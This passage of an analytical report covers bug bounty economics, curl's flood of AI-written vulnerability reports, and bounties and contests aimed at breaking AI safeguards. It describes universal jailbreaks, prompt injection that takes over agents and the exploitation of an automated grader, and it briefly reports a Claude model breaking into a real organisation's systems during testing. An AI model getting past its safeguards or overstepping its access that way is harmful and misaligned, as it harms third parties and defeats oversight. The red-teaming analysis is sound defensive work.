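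On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreements had retroactively authorised the men's access, so there had been no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld the conviction. According to the Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe*, the decision means companies can no longer approve access to their own systems after the event, which threatens disclosure by researchers acting in good faith.

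The ruling should have little effect on most bounty work, because a published program gives permission before the hunter starts. It matters more to someone who finds a flaw by chance at a company with no program, or who accidentally goes outside a program's scope. The company can still decline to sue that person, but its approval after the fact may not make the access lawful. HackerOne said in its statement that the organisation running a program always decides whether a hacker's conduct is authorised. After the ruling, an organisation that wants to protect hunters has to make that decision in advance.

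### The law since 2022

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. Marketplace (2022) traces the change to *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for a bribe. The officer had permission to use the database, and the court held that misusing that access didn't violate the part of the law prosecutors relied on.

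The policy covers people who test in a way designed to avoid harm and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. It doesn't protect someone who looks for flaws in order to extort a system's owner, so it wouldn't have helped the men who took Uber's data. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies. A company can still sue under the CFAA if its losses are large enough, and those losses may include the cost of investigating and repairing the flaw. A hunter could therefore face a claim based partly on work that the report made necessary, so a company's promise not to sue remains valuable.

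The European Union has limited how long vendors can keep some flaws to themselves. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not directly to the public.

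A hunter's report doesn't by itself require the vendor to notify the authorities, because that duty applies only when there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack. If such evidence appears while the report is waiting in triage, the vendor must notify them within a day, whatever its agreement with the hunter says about confidentiality.

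## AI-written reports and automated bug hunters

Hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues rated slow or missing replies as their greatest difficulty, and AI tools have since lengthened the queues of reports awaiting review. Writing a report by hand might take an hour, and that effort used to discourage the weakest claims. If the reward is $1,000 and the hunter values an hour at $50, sending a report pays only if the program has at least a 5% chance of accepting it. If an AI model can write the report for $1, a 0.1% chance is enough.

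The cost of checking reports has not fallen as much as the cost of writing them. Someone still has to read each report, set up the software and try to reproduce the flaw, which costs perhaps $100. If a vendor receives 1,000 claims that each have a 0.1% chance of being real, it spends $100,000 to find one flaw on average. This is the over-submission problem that Laszka and colleagues modelled, with the hunter's cost close to zero.

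AI tools can also overload a bounty program by finding real flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Filtering out false reports does very little to reduce that load. The open-source project curl had a problem with false reports in 2025 and with too many real flaws in 2026.

### curl's paid program

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that phones, cars, televisions and servers run about thirty billion copies of it. No company owns the project, and a handful of maintainers check its security reports. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, writes publicly about how they do this.

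The curl project opened a bounty program on HackerOne in April 2019, and the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, paid the rewards. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the program found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. That averages at least $1,150 each, about what Google paid for Chrome flaws a decade earlier.

For years, somewhat more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, so the team read six or seven reports to find each vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and the team had to read more than 20. If each report takes three hours to check, the time spent per real vulnerability rose from about 20 hours to more than 60.

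Bad reports existed before AI-written ones. In an earlier count, *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg found that 65.3% of reports described no bug. Some came from people who had run a scanner and hoped one of its findings would earn money. The AI-written ones, which he calls "slop", could take a long time to disprove. Stenberg (2025) reported in his newsletter that curl received twelve submissions on HackerOne in one week of December 2025 and confirmed none. The team was also handling good reports that week, some of them sent by email.

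False reports may not fully explain the fall in the confirmed share. The number of reports slightly more than doubled in 2025. If real reports had kept arriving at the old rate, the share would have fallen only to about 7%, so real reports seem to have become a little rarer too. Stenberg thought hunters might already have found the easy flaws. But these numbers are rough, and stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl* (2026) lists nine published curl vulnerabilities in each of 2024 and 2025.

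Stenberg suspected that the promise of money was a big part of the problem. Money can't be the only cause, because HackerOne's data showed no meaningful increase in reports at other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails.

### After the money stopped

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. At the same time it moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. By February 12 the number of reports had fallen, but Stenberg (2026) warned in his newsletter that the move to GitHub might be the reason. Some slop was still arriving. The team had also confirmed a flaw that had been in the code for more than two decades, which someone had reported with no prospect of a reward.

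GitHub's system lacked features the team wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports. The project therefore went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl security moves again*.

More reports then came in, and they were much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that in April they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and that 15–16% were real vulnerabilities. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. By late May, Stenberg was counting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. In November, he counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far that year, almost as many as the bounty program had paid for in nearly seven years.

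When curl ended rewards, the number of reports fell for only a few weeks. Their quality recovered, but curl had changed both its payments and its platform while hunters were getting better tools. When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Experience at other projects supports that explanation. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 of them told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. One was Firefox, which has long paid bounties, so the improvement probably didn't depend on ending rewards. Removing the money may still have kept some people from sending false reports. To measure that effect, a platform would have to end rewards at a random selection of similar programs and keep them at the rest.

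Hunters may also want a CVE listing as public credit, and ending cash rewards does nothing to discourage disputes over these listings. In December 2025 the curl project fixed a bug in how curl checked website certificates but declined to call it a vulnerability, because an attack would have needed a hostname that the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue. Stenberg describes answering essentially the same question three times before MITRE agreed with curl in June 2026.

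### More real flaws than time to fix them

The table gives a rough estimate of how curl's problem changed. It uses rounded figures from Stenberg's posts for the rate of reports and the share confirmed. It assumes that each report takes three hours to check and that each real flaw takes ten more hours to repair and document.

| Per week | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7 |
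| Share confirmed | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Hours spent checking | 4.8 | 10.5 | 21.0 |
| Hours spent repairing | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Total hours | 7.2 | 12.3 | 31.5 |

In 2025, a perfect filter for false reports would have cut the weekly work from about 12 hours to two. In spring 2026, it would have left about 14 hours a week, more than the total weekly work in 2025. The actual load was heavier because about 43% of reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs that also needed fixing. In May, Stenberg spent almost all his working time on security reports.

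HackerOne's figures show a similar gap across many organisations. Rice (2026) reports in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76% from a year earlier. About a quarter were valid, as before, but organisations fixed only 19% more vulnerabilities. If they had been keeping up a year earlier, they would now be falling behind by about 3,800 vulnerabilities a month.

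The size of that gap is uncertain. A quarter of the March submissions is about 11,700 valid reports, whereas HackerOne's total for the year to June 2026 averages 7,700 a month. March was a record month, but the two figures may also be based on different definitions of a valid report. The platform-wide average also obscures differences between programs such as curl's, where the valid share had fallen by two thirds. Organisations fixed critical flaws in a median of under 15 days, so the backlog probably consists mostly of less serious ones.

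Rice also reports that high and critical flaws rose to 32% of valid findings, from 26–28% before. It is hard to tell whether flaws are getting worse, because severity depends on who rates them. The curl team refuses to use CVSS, so outsiders score its flaws. Their average score on stack.watch rose from 5.8 in 2025 to 7.6 in 2026, in the high range. Yet as late as May, the curl team had rated every flaw it had found in the past few years as low or medium.

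The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on March 27, 2026. HackerOne (2026), which runs the program, said it paused because AI-assisted research had changed the balance between what people find and what open-source projects can repair. The program paid for a flaw only after the affected project had confirmed it, fixed it and published an advisory, so a false report could not earn a payout. By the time of the pause, it had paid out more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

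The program gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, so the project received $200 of a $1,000 reward. If a repair takes ten hours and a developer's time costs $100 an hour, $200 pays for two of those hours. An even split would pay for five, but only if the project could find someone qualified to do the work.

Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program on October 1, 2026, and promised an update in early 2027.

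Maintainers are also seeing more rediscovery. According to etn.se's *New problem*, people sometimes report the same flaw several days in a row. Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, has seen this too. Under Rescorla's inequality, more rediscovery strengthens the case for reporting flaws. At a rediscovery rate of 50%, reporting would reduce harm as long as secret attacks did more damage than public ones. But nobody has measured a rate that high for ordinary flaws, and maintainers are likely to remember the most striking duplicates.

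### Scanners and their false alarms

Some AI tools search a whole codebase and report what they find. curl's maintainers have checked the results of several, so their counts don't depend on the companies that make the tools. Three of them (AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security) led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Stenberg estimates that a dozen or more of the findings became published vulnerabilities.

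The maintainers have published more detailed results for two scans with tools from the AI company Anthropic.

| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Anthropic first released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code. Its report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Three others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

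OSS Scanner is a service that checks important open-source projects. The team confirmed five of the service's 45 claims, and all five were of low severity. Stenberg notes that the project had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted more of the claims a year earlier.

Across the two scans, 12% of the claims were confirmed, a slightly lower share than for the reports people sent in the spring. However, 41 of OSS Scanner's 45 claims pointed to something that needed fixing, although the scanner greatly overrated how much these problems mattered for security.

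Stenberg says that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways nobody would. That is a good reason to give a flaw low priority if only an application's programmer could choose the combination, but not if an attacker can, because attackers look for unusual inputs on purpose.

AI tools can also find serious flaws. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl, which kept using memory after releasing it. A malicious server could, in principle, exploit this to run code on a computer that was uploading a file. The curl team thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult, but rated the flaw's severity high and brought its next release forward by two weeks. As of May, the last curl flaw with that rating dated from October 2023.

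Mythos had examined code for the same web protocol and reported no memory-safety flaws in May. The scan missed the mistake, unless it was added to curl later. A scan that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, even when the tool is very capable.

Stenberg concluded from the May scan that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. But he pointed out that earlier tools had already removed many of the easier bugs, as Brady and colleagues' model would predict. A less-tested project would probably get a much longer list from Mythos.

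### Keeping out bad reports

Every rule that keeps out bad reports also keeps out some people who have found real flaws. One such rule, used in Schechter's market, requires a working demonstration. Google now favours short reports with a clear demonstration, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). The company says it cut standard Chrome rewards because AI tools make it easy to write detailed reports of little value.

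Requiring a demonstration excludes hunters who can spot a flaw in source code but can't build an attack that uses it. It is also a weaker filter now that AI tools can write many demonstrations. OSS Scanner's 45 claims came with code to reproduce them, but 40 weren't vulnerabilities. A demonstration can show that a program misbehaves, but a person has to decide whether the misbehaviour harms anyone's security.

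GitHub has chosen to favour hunters with a good record. On July 27, 2026, it was due to cut public rewards by at least half, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw that had earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more would earn $10,000, while an invitation-only tier would pay $30,000 or more. If the lower public rewards lead newcomers to go elsewhere, GitHub will lose some of the variety that makes outside testing useful.

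A strict reputation requirement would work badly for curl, because most of its reports come from people who have never reported to it before. HackerOne's reputation system and settings also failed to keep out enough false reports in 2025. GitHub could test its own approach by counting serious, valid reports from first-time hunters before and after the change.

Programs could also charge a fee or deposit. The curl project decided against this because international payments, refunds and complaints would create more work, and some people with real findings would stay away. Stenberg has not ruled it out. A fee makes less sense for a program that offers no rewards, since honest reporters would be paying to help the project. A refundable deposit fits a paid program better, but it would be hardest on hunters in poor countries. The case for deposits still rests on economic models rather than results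 from programs that have tried them.

HackerOne handles the extra volume with an AI system, Hai, which sorts new reports, looks for duplicates and helps human analysts check whether findings are real. Rice says the company could not process its current volume without this investment, but gives no error rate. Wrongly accepting a report wastes a few hours of someone's time. Wrongly rejecting one is more serious because a real flaw may stay open, as happened when human reviewers turned away the report about Steam.

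Triage depends on telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, and curl's scans show that AI tools are still bad at this. HackerOne could measure how often its triage rejects real vulnerabilities by having experts re-examine a random sample of rejected reports, and publish the result.

Ending rewards altogether excludes people who need the income. curl can evidently get plenty of reports without paying, but it is famous, anyone can read its code, and a flaw in it attracts attention. A small company's website has none of these advantages, so curl's experience is poor evidence of what would happen if such a company stopped paying.

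### Getting more flaws fixed

Paying for patches as well as findings would help get flaws fixed. Software can do part of the checking before a person has to look at a patch. The curl project, for example, runs about 200 automated tests on proposed changes, and Stenberg credits such tests with preventing a flood of bad code contributions.

A patch can pass every test and still be the wrong repair. Some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often maintainers had to work out the repair themselves. One patch would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove. Paying only for patches would also exclude hunters who can't write code in curl's language, so a bounty program would do better to pay for the finding and the repair separately.

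On October 26, 2026, the curl project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions have fallen below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. Secrecy matters less when flaws are often rediscovered, because other people may already know about them. Each report still takes the same amount of work, so the policy will succeed only if enough outsiders help.

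The project had earlier stopped accepting vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026, though customers with paid support contracts still got help. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) had announced the pause. If one report had arrived each day and 15% had been real, about five real flaws would have waited an average of more than two weeks to be reported. That delay puts users at risk, but they would wait much longer for repairs if exhausted maintainers quit.

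Stenberg would prefer that companies using curl buy support contracts so the project could pay more developers, but he doesn't expect many to.

Rice recommends removing whole classes of mistakes instead of fixing flaws one at a time. The curl developers are doing some of this by changing how the code keeps track of memory. However, Stenberg calculates that using a language that prevents memory errors would probably have avoided only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. A complete rewrite in such a language would have left the other 67 and probably added new ones.

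Reports may eventually slow as AI tools run out of older flaws to find. If the tools increase total testing tenfold within a year or two, Brady and colleagues' model implies that maintainers will receive reports of as many flaws in that time as they once did over a much longer period. Discoveries should then decline unless people keep searching harder, although new code will keep adding flaws. curl's developers could check for this decline in older flaws, because the project's advisories record which versions each flaw affects. If the old flaws are running out, a growing share of new reports should concern recent code.

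## Bounties and public contests on AI models

AI companies also pay outsiders to look for flaws in their products. Some of these flaws are ordinary vulnerabilities, such as a mistake on ChatGPT's website that lets one customer read another's conversations. Others are failures of a model's safeguards. A jailbreak, for instance, is an input that makes a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A model may also behave badly when nobody is attacking it, for example by deleting files its user wanted to keep.

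Vendors designed bounties for ordinary software vulnerabilities, where a programmer can usually find and repair the faulty code and a reviewer can confirm the report by repeating the steps. A jailbreak exploits tendencies spread throughout a trained model, so blocking one wording may leave many others that work. Unprovoked bad behaviour may appear in only one conversation out of thousands, so a hunter who sees it may be unable to reproduce it.

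When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it offered $200 to $20,000 for ordinary vulnerabilities only. It excluded jailbreaks, false answers and other model behaviour on the grounds that these were not separate bugs that engineers could fix directly. By March 2026 the program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or about 12 a month.

### What the companies pay for

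OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI also topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. If hunters expect it to do the same next time, they have less reason to hold back reports when an increase seems likely.

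In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate public program for safety problems that don't count as conventional vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Much of it concerns agents, AI systems that browse, send messages or take other actions for a user. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can take over an agent by putting instructions in a web page it reads. OpenAI rewards such an attack only if it works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten earns nothing, even though it would take over about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read the page. The rule can also be hard to apply. If an attack works in five out of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%.

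The safety program also accepts reports of other harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material. An agent that harms its own user by accident may not qualify, even though that wording could cover unprovoked behaviour, because ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* lists abuse by an attacker among the conditions. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

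Wang and colleagues name OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as companies with AI bounties. The Google and Microsoft amounts in the table come from the companies' 2025 rules for AI products.

| Company | Ordinary vulnerabilities | Safeguard failures | Unprovoked behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | Up to $50,000, biology only, vetted applicants | Up to $7,500 in some cases, public |
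| Anthropic | Rewards through HackerOne | Up to $35,000, biology only, accepted applicants | No separate reward |
| Google | Up to $30,000 with bonuses, public | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Microsoft | Up to $30,000, public | Unpaid if only the attacker is affected | Unpaid |

Google pays when an attack makes an AI product do something harmful in another person's account or home, such as unlocking a door. It sends complaints about objectionable answers to product feedback. Microsoft excludes prompt injections that affect only the person who wrote them. These rules make sense for a security team, since someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them has harmed nobody else. But the rules leave out a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, because the victims may not use the product.

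Hunters also have difficulty finding some behaviour that models show without being provoked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found them in July 2026 by reviewing its transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. A hunter with access only to the public product could not have seen those tests.

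### Anthropic's invited bounty

The best-documented AI bounty tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check user inputs and the main model's outputs and block material that breaks a written list of rules. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024), Anthropic invited experienced jailbreakers to apply for early access and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

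*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting a model that reliably gets past its safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and produces detailed, specific harmful information. The paper concentrates on them because a person without training would need help with many steps to make a weapon and couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

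For the bounty, participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. If that model averaged 12 points, an answer with six points counted as a success. The reward rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

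About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. They used participants' own reports to calibrate the estimate, so it may be too high. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or roughly $20 an hour.

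None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers required only half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. Nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required the full detail, no report had answers to more than five questions, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports.

The result depended on which questions Anthropic chose. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. If every question had been as easy as the easiest one, someone might well have won.

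Grading was difficult too. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grader rather than defeating the classifiers, so many high-scoring answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest. One report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak relied on a programming error that let participants see up to 128 tokens (very roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged the output. The researchers didn't count this as a classifier failure, but an attacker wouldn't care about the distinction, so a bounty on the whole product should pay for such a flaw.

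The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, most of which was presumably harmless. No company could sell a chatbot like that, so the result is weak evidence of how secure a usable product would be.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a single universal jailbreak counted as success, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' simple model of a multi-step process provides a counterargument. It assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If every step needs a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and for 20 steps it is about 0.004%.

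The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. The model fits a beginner who relies on the AI model for everything. Willison's objection is a good one for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, because that person needs only one answer.

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past its classifiers on a public website. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

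According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the challenge. The company based its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 11 hours each.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline because that participant had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for other questions. The other two used methods that weren't universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, including prizes it had not originally promised.

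| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry for most of the program | Automated grader throughout |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The most obvious explanation for the different outcomes is that Anthropic had made the classifiers less strict. By February 2025 it had a version that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The challenge probably used that version, in which case participants faced a system that let far more through. Sharma and colleagues had found the improved method at least as robust as the prototype in automated tests, but they warned that nobody had designed those attacks to target the new system.

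Feedback may matter as much. In the public challenge, a participant could submit an answer, see whether it passed and try again. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to test an answer by following it, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and close the gaps those users found.

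The difference could also be luck. If each invited participant had been as likely to find a universal jailbreak as each of the 339 people in the challenge, the chance that all 183 would fail is (338/339)¹⁸³, or 58%. If success depends on hours spent rather than the number of people, the chance of no success in 4,720 hours is still about 28%. These estimates are rough because they rest on a single success, but they suggest that the two results don't establish that the prototype was harder to break.

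To find out what made the difference, Anthropic would have to give two similar groups the same classifiers and questions and let only one group use the grader freely.

### Bounties on biological safeguards

Later bounties have concentrated on biology, and their organisers have published much less about the results.

| Company and date | Model tested | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | $25,000 |
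| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, rules of March 2026 | Latest model | Not stated | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered its top prize for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten questions. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts, which partly addresses Willison's objection. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes but required that the winning prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation system.

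In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the test from ten questions to five and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. Fewer questions make a universal jailbreak easier to claim. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. The new questions may have been harder, though.

OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and private that July and doubled the reward, but didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000. Its announcements of the earlier rounds don't report results either. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded, or because someone had and the company wanted more attempts.

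Anthropic (2025) likewise gave no result when it closed its May 2025 bounty and moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does report results for a later generation of Anthropic's classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers, since some people might have been using the free access for other purposes. Raw totals from such a program can therefore overstate how much participants searched for flaws.

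Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now pays for each new universal jailbreak, so a hunter can still earn a reward after someone else has received one. Accepted applicants must sign a confidentiality agreement. They may tell others that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements cover all prompts, answers and findings.

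Keeping the questions and successful prompts secret makes sense because they could help someone make a weapon. The number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of questions they answered would help an attacker very little. Anthropic published all three figures after its first bounty, and OpenAI could do the same.

Companies also search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip to look for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running 80 chips for a year. A bounty therefore adds most if people find jailbreaks that this kind of search misses. OpenAI could measure this by recording whether its automated system had already found each jailbreak that bounty hunters report.

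### Deciding how bad a jailbreak is

AI developers have no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks of CVSS, the imperfect scale that software bounties use to rate the severity of flaws. Anthropic acknowledged the lack of such a scale when it invited hunters to submit ways of getting past the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it had released in June 2026.

That release came after more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing that found no universal jailbreak, according to Security Point Break (2026). Anthropic still said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone could use them widely.

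After a jailbreak of the model, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily the attacker can use it for harm, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak.

SecurityBrief UK explains that the scale compares the help a jailbreak gives with what is already available. Help in finding a software flaw would be a major gain before the flaw became public, but no gain once ordinary scanners could find it. The same jailbreak can so become less serious even if the model doesn't change. This makes sense for measuring danger, but it makes rewards harder for bounty hunters to predict.

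A hunter and a company can also disagree about whether a jailbreak occurred. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information available elsewhere. Outsiders would need to see the examples to judge who was right, but publishing them could be dangerous if the researcher's claim was true.

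### Three public contests

Contests can attract people who would not apply to a private bounty. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2021, Twitter offered prizes totalling $7,000 for evidence of harm from its photo-cropping algorithm. Twitter released the code, so entrants could run as many tests as they liked on their own computers. Judges scored entries on the kind of harm, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence.

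Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize in Twitter's contest. He altered computer-generated faces and found that the cropping algorithm tended to favour ones that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Judges can check a tendency across many faces, whereas a single badly cropped photo would have proved little. The contest is therefore good evidence that a bounty can cover behaviour like this, which no attacker has to provoke, when entrants can run many trials.

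At the same conference in 2023, 2,244 people tested language models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions. They chose from 21 challenges, which included both attacks, such as extracting hidden information, and ordinary mistakes, such as getting a model to make false claims or mathematical errors. Participants submitted conversations that they thought had met a challenge, and graders awarded points for those they accepted.

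The event produced more than 17,000 conversations. If each person took part in one session, they spent about 1,900 hours in total, two fifths of the time spent on Anthropic's invited bounty, with 12 times as many people. Under Brady and colleagues' model, many short searches should be good at finding easy flaws. They are much less suitable for finding a universal jailbreak, since active participants in the invited bounty spent about 26 hours each and found none.

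Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for about $170,000. They tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Automated judges assessed the attempts, and people could review disputed decisions.

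The organisers counted 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The success rate was only about 3.3%, but an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 would succeed at least once 97% of the time. When the organisers later reused the best attacks, nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

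Gray Swan's contest counted one broken rule in one setting as a success, while Anthropic's participants had to get detailed answers to every question. By Gray Swan's standard, the invited bounty also had dozens of successes, since participants got past the safeguards on the easiest question in more than 30 reports. These numbers therefore don't mean that Gray Swan's entrants were better than Anthropic's, or that the agents were thousands of times weaker than the classifiers.

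### When nobody wins

A round without a winner is most informative when the organiser publishes how many hours people spent trying. If successes come at a constant rate, then no success in n hours means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. For the 4,720 hours of the invited bounty, that upper limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. For the 1,000 hours spent on Fable 5, it is about one per 330 hours, and a team of four working full-time would put in 330 hours in about two weeks.

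The real rate probably isn't constant, because people learn as they go. All four complete passes in Anthropic's public challenge came on its last two days. If the company had closed the challenge after five days, it could have reported that thousands of people had tried and none had passed.

Rewards limit how long people will search. Suppose 100 equally skilled people compete for a single prize of $25,000, and there is a 50% chance that anyone wins it. Each can expect to win $125 on average, which pays for two and a half hours at $50 an hour. Some will keep searching out of curiosity or to build a reputation, but a confidentiality agreement limits how much a discovery can help their reputation. Sharma and colleagues point out that they paid participants for answers half as detailed as the unguarded model's, so participants might have found stronger attacks if they had had more incentive to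 look for them.

By Schechter's measure, an unclaimed $15,000 reward suggests that a universal jailbreak costs at least $15,000 to find, which would deter an amateur but not a government. Vetted applicants may also differ from the attackers a company fears most. They have passed some kind of background check and agreed to the rules, whereas a real attacker can take a year, hire specialists and combine several partial jailbreaks.

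Some test conditions make an attack easier than it would be in practice. Participants in the invited bounty knew how the system worked, received feedback on their answers and had no reason to fear that Anthropic would close their accounts. If people fail under those conditions, the jailbreaks they already knew probably don't work. Sharma and colleagues noted that several well-known universal methods that work against unguarded models were absent from the successful reports.

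A company could learn more from a round in which nobody breaks its new system by secretly including an older system that it already knows how to break. If participants found the known jailbreak within 500 hours but found none in the new system after 5,000, the new safeguards would look much stronger. If they also missed the known jailbreak, their failure to break the new system would be very weak evidence that it is secure.

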